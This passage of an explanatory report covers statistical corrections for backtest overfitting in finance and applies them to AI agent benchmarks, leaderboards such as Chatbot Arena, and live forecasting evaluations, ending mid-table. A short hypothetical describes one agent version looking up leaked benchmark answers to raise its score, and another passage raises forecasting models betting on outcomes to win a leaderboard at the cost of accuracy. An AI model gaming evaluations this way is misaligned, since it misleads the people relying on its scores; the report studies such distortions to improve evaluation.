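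Researchers usually want a deflated ratio of at least 95%, so this strategy would fail. Yet the best of 45 independent worthless strategies would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years only about 1.8% of the time. The results differ because the deflated ratio measures confidence that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above the hurdle of 1.0, which is harder to establish than a true ratio above 0. A deflated ratio below 95% is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is worthless.

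### White's Reality Check

The deflated Sharpe ratio depends on an estimate of how many trials were independent. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, avoids this estimate by using the daily results of every trial.

The test compares all the models with a benchmark, such as holding a share index. The researcher calculates each model's average daily advantage over the benchmark and notes the largest. To find out how large that number could be by luck, she creates an artificial history by drawing stretches of days at random from the real one, allowing repeats, until she has the original number of days. Drawing stretches instead of single days keeps any connection between one day's result and the next.

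For each model, she calculates the average advantage in the artificial history and subtracts that model's average advantage in the real history. The difference is due only to which days she happened to draw. She records the largest difference among the models and repeats the process 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest difference exceeds the largest average advantage in the real history.

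The test evaluates all the models on the same artificial history each time, so two models with nearly identical forecasts have nearly identical luck. The test therefore accounts for similar trials without requiring an estimate of N.

White tested the Reality Check on forecasts of the S&P 500. He took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices and built a model from every possible set of three, for a total of 3,654 models. Over 758 trading days from 1991 to 1994, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036, which looks like strong evidence. The Reality Check gave a p-value of 0.204, meaning that a search of this size would produce such a lead by luck about one time in five.

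Several researchers can also use the test to continue one another's search without revealing their models. They must first agree on the data, the benchmark and how to generate artificial histories. Each then needs to pass on only the largest advantage found so far and the largest difference in each artificial history.

The Reality Check can miss a good model when very bad ones are tested alongside it, because it treats every model as though it were truly as good as the benchmark. If a researcher adds a thousand wildly erratic strategies that lose money, their large random swings raise the threshold that the best model must meet, even though they had little chance of being the best themselves. Peter Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) divides each model's advantage by its standard error, so that erratic models don't dominate. It also stops treating a model as equal to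 the benchmark if the model did clearly worse, which it defines as at least √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the benchmark, where n is the number of days. For White's 758 days, that is about 1.9 standard errors.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A simpler safeguard is to choose a strategy on one part of the data and test it on the rest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) argues that this is unreliable in finance. The conclusion can depend on which years are used for testing. One rule of thumb requires at least 1,000 observations, which is almost 20 years for a strategy that trades once a week. Researchers can also keep trying strategies until one does well on both parts.

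Their alternative uses every part of the history both to choose a strategy and to test it:

1. Make a table of returns with one row for each period and one column for each trial.
2. Divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half the blocks and find the trial that did best in them.
4. Rank that trial against all the others in the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870.

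The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen trial ranks below the median in the remaining blocks.

A small example has three strategies and four one-year blocks. Strategy A gains 5% every year. Strategy B returns 12%, 1%, −4% and −3%, and strategy C returns −3%, −2%, 10% and 1%. For simplicity, the example adds up the returns instead of calculating Sharpe ratios.

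| Years used to choose | Best strategy | Its rank in the other two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B | 3rd |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1st |
| 1 and 4 | A | 1st |
| 2 and 3 | A | 1st |
| 2 and 4 | A | 1st |
| 3 and 4 | C | 3rd |

The chosen strategy ranks below the median in two of the six splits, so the probability is 33%. This is no better than chance, because a strategy picked at random from three would also rank third, and so below the median, a third of the time. With many strategies, a random pick would rank below the median about half the time.

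Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the method on 1,000 days of random prices. They searched 8,800 versions of a rule that bought or sold on a fixed day each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below 0. Their method gave a 55% probability of overfitting, close to the 50% expected from luck alone. They then added a real effect to the random prices by raising average returns in the first five trading days of each month. The best version then had a ratio of 1.54, and the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

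They suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability exceeds 5%, the usual threshold in statistical tests. That rule would also have rejected the real monthly effect. A fixed limit is hard to defend because the probability depends on the other strategies tried. If all the strategies are about equally good, the winner's rank in the remaining blocks is mostly luck, so the probability is high even though any of them would make money.

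The method also can't detect look-ahead bias. A strategy that uses next week's prices would do best in nearly every split, so its probability of overfitting would be close to 0. It would also pass the deflated Sharpe ratio and the Reality Check. A researcher therefore has to remove temporal leakage before applying these corrections.

### Bonferroni, false discoveries and the case for a higher bar

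Academic studies of share returns usually report a t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. For a strategy's average return, it is approximately the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. By convention, a result is significant if its t-statistic is above 2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 5%. But the best of 45 worthless strategies has an average t-statistic of M(45) = 2.24, which is above that threshold.

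The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed p-value of 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. A less strict version, which Corradi and Distaso call a step-down method, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and relaxes the limit at each step. With K tests, the limit is 0.05/K for the first p-value, 0.05/(K − 1) for the second, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit.

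A researcher who expects many real effects may instead control the false discovery rate, accepting a few false findings as long as they make up no more than 5% of her findings on average. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the limit for the j-th lowest of K p-values is 0.05 × j/K. She finds the highest p-value within its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a lower p-value. The table applies the three rules to five tests.

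| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Step-down limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts one result, the step-down method accepts two, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini–Hochberg can fail when the tests depend on one another in certain ways. A stricter version that works under any dependence divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and here it would accept only the first result.

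Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu applied these methods to published research in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016). They catalogued 316 factors, which are characteristics or risks that researchers had proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. They argued that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Teaching material such as *Backtesting and Validation* now also describes a t-statistic threshold of 2 as too lenient.

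With 316 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/316, or a t-statistic above 3.78, which is higher than the bar of 3. Harvey, Liu and Zhu also used the strict version of false-discovery control, and got bars of 2.78 for a 5% rate of false discoveries and 3.39 for a 1% rate. A bar of 3 falls between the two. They said the bar should be lower for factors derived from economic theory than for those found by searching data.

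Raising the bar for t-statistics also rejects more real factors. Suppose researchers test 1,000 factors, of which 100 are real, and the real ones have t-statistics that vary around 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1. With a bar of 2, about 79 real factors and 41 worthless ones pass, so about a third of the discoveries are false. With a bar of 3, about 42 real factors and two worthless ones pass. The false share falls to about 5%, but researchers miss more than half of the real factors.

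*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) expresses the correction as a "haircut", the amount by which an investor should reduce a reported Sharpe ratio. One way to calculate it is to convert the ratio to a p-value, multiply that by the number of tests, and convert the result back to a ratio. With 20 tests on ten years of data, this reduces a ratio of 1.0 to 0.68, a 32% haircut, and a ratio of 1.5 to 1.3, a 14% haircut. A flat discount would therefore reduce the strongest results too much and weak ones too little.

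### Whether published findings replicate

Other researchers dispute that most published findings are false. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt hundreds of predictors of share returns in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022). Of the 161 that the original papers had found clearly significant, 98% again had t-statistics above 1.96. This shows that the original calculations were mostly sound, but it is little evidence against luck, because a lucky result will appear again when somebody repeats the same test on largely the same data.

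Their earlier paper, *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), estimates that journals' preference for good results accounts for only 12% of the average published return. Many published predictors have t-statistics above 4, which is hard to explain by luck. Among worthless factors with t-statistics above 2, only about one in 700 would also exceed 4, so researchers would have to have tried an enormous number of factors without publishing them. Returns fall after publication but don't disappear.

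Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen also found that most factors replicate, in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They studied 153 factors across 93 countries with a statistical model that pulls each estimate towards zero and towards the results of similar factors. They disagree with Harvey, Liu and Zhu about what a large number of factors implies. Under Bonferroni, each additional test weakens the evidence for all the others because it is another chance for a lucky result, whereas in their model related factors can support one another. If shares that are cheap relative to their earnings do well, and so do shares cheap relative to sales or assets, each result makes the others more believable.

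The results from other countries are their best evidence, since many of the original studies used only American data. But share prices around the world move together, so 93 countries provide far fewer than 93 independent tests.

The answer also depends on which predictors researchers include and how they measure returns. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020) that 65% of 452 predictors failed to reach even a t-statistic of 1.96. They gave less weight to very small companies, whose shares are costly to trade and often show the strongest effects. Chen and Zimmermann instead judged each predictor against what its original paper had claimed, and some of those papers had not claimed a significant result.

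The case that most published factors contain something real seems stronger than the case that most are luck, but it gives little reason to trust the winner of an automated search. Suppose a computer tests a million strategies, and one in a thousand is real and as strong as the factors in the earlier example. About 420 real strategies would pass a bar of 3, along with some 2,700 worthless ones. Even that bar is much too low for such a search, because 87% of the discoveries would be false.

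### What every method needs

All these corrections require an honest count of the trials. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding trials to a well-known fraud. A con artist emails 1,024 people, telling half that market prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After ten months, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to trust him with her savings. She can't judge his record without knowing that he also sent forecasts to 1,023 other people.

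Leaving out some trials can reverse a conclusion. In the earlier example, the best of 45 trials had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 87%. If the researcher reported only 10 trials with the same spread, the hurdle would fall from 1.0 to 0.7 and the deflated ratio would rise to 96%, above the usual standard.

Bailey and colleagues recommend counting every strategy the researcher tested. If a computer improves a strategy step by step, they count only the final version. They also warn against adding strategies that were bound to fail, because the winner would easily outrank them and its estimated probability of overfitting would be too low.

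Other people's trials matter too. Even an investor who tests a single famous trading rule is testing one that has already been selected, because other people tried other rules on the same prices and gave up on them. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White added more rules to the 26 from an earlier study and applied the Reality Check to the whole set, using 100 years of Dow Jones index data. But nobody kept a list of the rules other people considered, so a researcher has to guess which ones to include.

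The correction must also account for how similar the strategies are, because similar strategies provide fewer chances for a lucky result. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of r, the expected best result is √(1 − r) times what it would be if they were independent. With r = 0.8, the best of 45 worthless strategies tested on five years of data has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.45 instead of 1.0, so a test that treated them as independent would be far too strict.

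In the search on random prices, the best of the 8,800 versions had a ratio of 1.27 over four years, about what 100 independent trials would produce. If all 8,800 had been independent, the expected best would have been about 1.9. This comparison is rough because it comes from one random series.

Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in the trials' returns. Any such estimate is approximate and depends on the measure of performance. When White scored 3,654 models on predicting the market's direction, his correction raised the best model's p-value as much as correcting for about 63 independent tests would. When he scored the same models by the size of their errors, the correction raised it from 0.107 to 0.367, which corresponds to only about four independent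 tests.

A researcher who saves the returns of every trial doesn't have to choose a single number of trials to correct for, because the Reality Check and the block-splitting method use those returns to account for similarities between trials. If the researcher saves only the winner's returns and a count of the trials, the main option is Bonferroni, which may reject a good strategy because it treats near-copies as separate attempts.

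## Counting and disclosing trials in agent benchmarks

AI developers rarely run an agent on a benchmark only once. Before publishing a score, a developer may have tried several versions of the model, different prompts and tools, and different limits on how long the model can reason. It may also have repeated the same run, or sent versions to a leaderboard and never released them. Each of these attempts is a trial if the developer could have published its score instead.

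### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and a developer tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 70%. If all the results were independent, each score would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points. The best of the 20 scores should be about 1.9 standard errors above the average, according to the expected-maximum formula from finance. The developer should expect its best version to score about 73.9%, which is 3.9 points above its true pass rate.

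In practice, the versions all work on the same 500 tasks, so their results are correlated. If every version always solves 300 of the tasks, never solves another 100, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the last 100, the average is still 70%, but only the results on the last 100 tasks vary by chance. The standard deviation between versions is then 5 tasks, or 1.0 point, and the best of 20 beats the average by only about 1.9 points. If the 500 tasks happen to be easier than usual, every version benefits equally, so this doesn't affect which one scores highest.

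Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by luck between identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two harnesses, ten times at each of two settings. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best of ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one of the harnesses, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the tasks had been independent trials, each with a 63.5% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been 2.15 points. Runs still differed at a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the model's output.

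Different versions are less alike than repeated runs of one version. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. If versions of an agent were this similar, the excess in the first example would shrink from 3.9 points to about 2.5.

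Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as one reason why years of reusing ImageNet have produced little sign of overfitting. But ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points. A benchmark with 500 tasks has a standard error ten times as large, so luck can raise the top score by much more.

Trying many settings can also lead to a better agent. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other, a difference far too large to be luck. Picking the better harness is a real improvement, and only the part of the score that comes from luck is inflation. Rerunning the chosen version removes luck that varies from run to run, but only testing it on new tasks removes the advantage of happening to suit the old ones.

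Repeated runs also help in comparing two agents. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, a researcher needs about five runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points on those tasks, and about 13 runs if the standard deviation is 1.8 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to measure the spread on their own benchmark, because it varies with the tasks and models. In simulations reported in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a statistical correction based on resampling lowered the winner's inflated score, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

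Choosing the best attempt at each task raises a score far more than choosing the best complete run. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. A published score therefore means little unless the developer states how many attempts the agent had.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

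Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators convert the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private model variants on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

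To show how luck could help, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test private variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, but this doesn't answer the criticism. The whole 17-point gap was luck, and a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that luck.

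The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results. One passage reports a benefit of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on how far apart the variants were assumed to be, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

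A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants should then score about 14 points too high. A larger gain would require variants that differ in how much voters like them, so it would partly reflect a real preference.

New votes reduce the part of the winner's score that is due to luck. If its first 3,000 votes put it 14 points too high, another 3,000 will halve the error. Discarding the votes cast before the selection would remove the error immediately.

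Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that Arena's first public response ignored the main issue, which was that companies could submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score. He added that the hidden scores would help people judge how well each company was doing.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the role of luck in scores but still lets companies test several variants anonymously and get the results privately. When a company releases one of these variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Models that never become public don't appear on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three.

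### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Researchers had already proposed ways to limit what competitors learn from a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed one for competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores.

Under their rule, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the previous best is 70% and the margin is one point. If the next submission scores 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If it scores 72.3%, the leaderboard shows 72%, because new scores are rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Participants therefore can't learn from small changes that may be luck.

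On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant can exploit those changes without any skill by submitting random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeping the submissions that score above half, and combining them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt tried this with 4,000 questions on the leaderboard and 8,000 held back. The combined submission appeared to do much better than chance on the leaderboard, but it did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Under the Ladder, the false gain was small. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, so the protection had little effect on honest participants.

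The Ladder would be less useful on a small agent benchmark. One version requires a new submission to beat the previous best by a margin of one standard error of the difference between them. If two agents differ on 15% of 500 tasks, the margin is about 1.7 points, so the leaderboard would hide most real gains of one point. A participant with several accounts can also get more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

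Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout, which works with two sets of data. The researcher can use the first set freely, but the second stays hidden behind a program. Each time she asks for a score, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the score on both sets.
2. If the two are close, it returns the score from the open set, so she learns only that the hidden score is similar.
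3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, where no method could be right more than 50% of the time. A researcher who used an ordinary hidden set both to choose variables and to test the result would have reported over 63% accuracy. The reusable holdout prevented this false gain.

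For agents, the open set could be public tasks and the hidden set private ones. The two sets would have to be equally difficult. Otherwise their scores would differ even without overfitting, and the budget would soon run out. Both methods also require the evaluator to control every score. They can't protect a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and tests are public, because developers can score their own agents as often as they like.

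### Winning a forecasting leaderboard with one bet

Forecasting leaderboards have another source of luck, because one event can decide many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025, many of which depended on who would win the presidential election. A careful forecaster would allow for both results, but one who assumed a particular winner would do either very well or very badly on all of those questions.

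They illustrate this with a hidden coin. Every question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. The honest forecast for each question is 50%. The table converts their example to Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast for every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
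| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins when there are enough questions. A developer who entered both of the other forecasters and published only the better result would almost always report a score of about 0.222.

The winner of a forecasting contest in 2022 said he had tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do the same. Even without such a strategy, if many models make different overconfident assumptions, the one whose assumption comes true is likely to finish first.

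Adding more questions that depend on the same election doesn't help, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be much too small. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different as-of dates, so that the election is still undecided in only one of them.

### Why more tasks make a leak look more certain

These remedies all deal with chance. Leakage is a bias, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 60% and leaked answers raise its measured rate to 64%. The table compares this false 4-point gain with the standard error.

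| Number of tasks | Standard error | False gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.19 points | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 points | 5.8 |

With 500 tasks, a cautious reader might dismiss the gain as luck, since the best of 20 independent versions would do about as well by chance. But the same gain on 5,000 tasks would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for a million trials, leaving the evaluator nearly certain of an improvement that doesn't exist.

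The other remedies fail in the same way. Repeating the run gives a more precise estimate of a score inflated by leakage. The Ladder would display the gain because the gain exceeds its margin. If the hidden tasks leaked as often as the open ones, the two scores would agree, and the reusable holdout would confirm the gain.

Trying many versions can also make leakage worse. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 5,000 tasks. Each would solve 60% of the tasks unaided, but one looks up leaked answers on a tenth of them. That version would average 64%, while the highest score among the other 19 should be about 61%. If the developer picks the version with the highest score, it will almost always be the one that looks up answers, so evaluators need to close the leaks first, as in finance.

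### Disclosure rules in finance and AI

Readers can correct for the number of trials or suspect a leak only if they know how the developer ran the test. In finance, the SEC's Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, treats a backtest as hypothetical performance, meaning results that none of the investment adviser's actual portfolios achieved. An adviser can advertise such results only if it has policies to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience and gives that audience enough information to understand the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. The rule doesn't explicitly require advisers to disclose how many strategies they tried.

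The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a voluntary code from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. A firm that claims to comply must group its accounts by strategy and report results for each group. Every fee-paying account that the firm manages at its own discretion must be in at least one group, and closed accounts stay in the record for the period when they were open. The firm therefore can't improve its record by leaving out accounts that did badly. It also can't combine backtested and real returns in a single track record.

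AI developers have no common standard for counting and disclosing trials. Bjarnason and colleagues write that most papers on agents report a score from a single run, and that researchers too rarely state how many runs they used. Some developers disclose more. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it described the agent's two tools and said that the model's SWE-bench Verified score was an average over ten runs. Liptay and colleagues report each model's reasoning setting, a limit of ten rounds of tool use and the average cost per question. They also ran their best single agent twice and got a Brier score of 0.130 both times.

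Network access is often harder to determine, as CAISI discovered with SWE-bench Verified. The centre recommends that benchmark developers document network access and other conditions, and that evaluators share transcripts, or at least a representative sample. After users discovered that agents could read future commits in SWE-bench, people could use the leaderboard's public transcripts to assess how much this had affected the results.

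| Information | Finance | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| How the test was run | Required for advertised backtests | Varies, with network access often missing |
| Unsuccessful results | GIPS keeps closed accounts in the record | Arena omits variants that stay private |
| Number of versions tried | Not explicitly required | Rarely reported |
| Outside checks | Optional under GIPS | Possible where transcripts are public |

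Agent benchmarks could adopt much of this without a regulator. GIPS is voluntary, but investors can refuse to hire a firm that doesn't follow it. A leaderboard could refuse any score submitted without the network settings, harness, reasoning limit, number of attempts per task and number of runs. It could also require transcripts and publish every submission, including those the developer would rather withdraw, just as firms that follow GIPS keep closed accounts in their performance records.

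Disclosure of the number of private trials is harder to enforce. A developer can run a public benchmark a hundred times and report five runs, and outsiders would have no way to know. In finance, a false statement about a track record can lead to a penalty, as it did for the investment firm F-Squared, but a leaderboard's operators can do little more than remove a score. If they keep the tasks secret and run the agents themselves, they can count the versions each developer submits instead of relying on the developer's word. Developers could still practise on similar public tasks, but they couldn't pick the version that got lucky on the secret ones.

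## Testing on events that have not yet happened

The surest way to keep later information out of a test is to finish the test before that information exists. In finance, this is called forward testing. A researcher fixes a strategy's rules, runs them on new prices as they arrive, and compares the results with the backtest. Live evaluation applies the same idea to AI agents by having them answer questions about events that have not yet happened.

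### Forward testing in finance

Firms usually start with paper trading, in which software records the orders a strategy would place each day without placing them. If the results remain good, the firm trades a small amount of real money. This shows the effects of fees, unfilled orders, and price changes that the firm's own trades cause, which paper trading can only estimate.

The rules must stay fixed throughout a forward test. If a researcher changes a rule after three months, they already know how those months went, so only later results count as a forward test of the new rule.

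Forward testing is slow. After six months, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.41, so a worthless strategy has a 24% chance of showing a ratio above 1. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. The number of trials also matters, because a firm that paper-trades 50 strategies and funds the best one is still selecting partly for luck.

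### How strategies do after the backtest

Thomas Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 trading algorithms that users of the website Quantopian had written and backtested (*All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, 2016). Each algorithm had at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below about 0.16. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

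That correlation is weak partly because the later results are noisy. If the true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1 and every later record lasted six months, even someone who knew all the true ratios could explain only 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of the variation in the later results. The correlation is also weak because the Sharpe ratio was a poor way to extract the useful information in the backtests. A machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it had not seen.

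Products that banks sell to investors also do much worse after launch than in backtests. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared backtests with live results for 215 rule-based strategies from 15 investment banks. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73%, and the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median ratio as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 of the strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio.

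The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6, so the two could cover very different markets. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% between the last three years before launch and the first three after it. The main result may understate the fall because of survivorship bias. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports a 90% fall for strategies that banks later withdrew.

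Banks may also launch strategies when they look their best. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, using data from the investment firm where Liu works. With every strategy scaled to a volatility of 10% a year, annual returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower after launch than before, a drop of 0.2 to 0.3 in the Sharpe ratio. When Liu compared each strategy with the average of others of the same kind, such as other momentum strategies, a good backtest predicted almost nothing about performance after launch. Strategies launched after the best periods for their kind also deteriorated by over four percentage points more than those launched after the worst.

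A backtest with no leakage and no lucky choice of rules could still mislead an investor if it covered an unusually good period.

### Separating bias from competition

A strategy can also fail because other investors copy it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated this effect from errors in the original research. They collected 97 characteristics that 80 published studies had used to predict share returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst, then compared the results across three periods.

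| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years the original study used | 0.582% | – |
| After those years, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier average, so they differ slightly from the falls in the raw averages, which are 31% and 55%.

A predictor's returns should drop as soon as the original data end if it was a lucky find, and after publication if investors learn about it from the journal. Luck and other statistical bias therefore account for at most 26% of the original return. The true share could be lower, because some traders may have read a draft before publication and started trading on it, which would also reduce returns. Publication then accounts for at least the remaining 32 percentage points of the decline.

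The second drop happens because others start using a predictor that had worked until then, so it is not a fault in the backtest. But the two causes are hard to separate fully. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell, with larger falls for newer discoveries. Both causes could explain this pattern, because later researchers had tried more ideas and later traders were quicker to use new discoveries.

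### Live benchmarks for forecasting agents

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems new questions in regular rounds. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, describes the rules. Each round has 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and 250 that a program generates from data such as share prices. The organisers fix the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when enough questions have resolved.

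The leaderboard adjusts each system's Brier score for question difficulty and converts the adjusted score B to an index, 100(1 − √B). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores about 50.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed closely by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. FutureSearch (2026) reported that by November the leading entry scored 69.5, and that FutureSearch's own best entry ranked 19th of 506 with 67.6.

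The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

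Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

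The other two large live benchmarks test different abilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, which takes questions from active prediction markets and asks for forecasts at several times before each event. Every model receives the same background material, so differences in search skill don't affect the result. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that lets agents do their own research. A program adds questions daily and later collects the answers, and the paper evaluates 25 models and agents this way. In 2026 the software company H2O.ai announced that it held three of the top four places, including first (*H2O.ai Super Agent tops FutureX leaderboard*). As Wang and colleagues point out, FutureX doesn't measure whether an agent's probabilities are well calibrated, so events that a high-ranking agent calls 70% likely may not happen 70% of the time.

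### Four models at the World Cup

A sports tournament makes a convenient live test because every question resolves on a known date. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI assistants about each of the 104 matches roughly 24 hours before kickoff. The assistants could search the web. They gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money.

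The Brier scores in the table add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. The third column shows the share of each model's bets that went against the bookmakers' favourite.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets against the favourite | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.469 | – | – |
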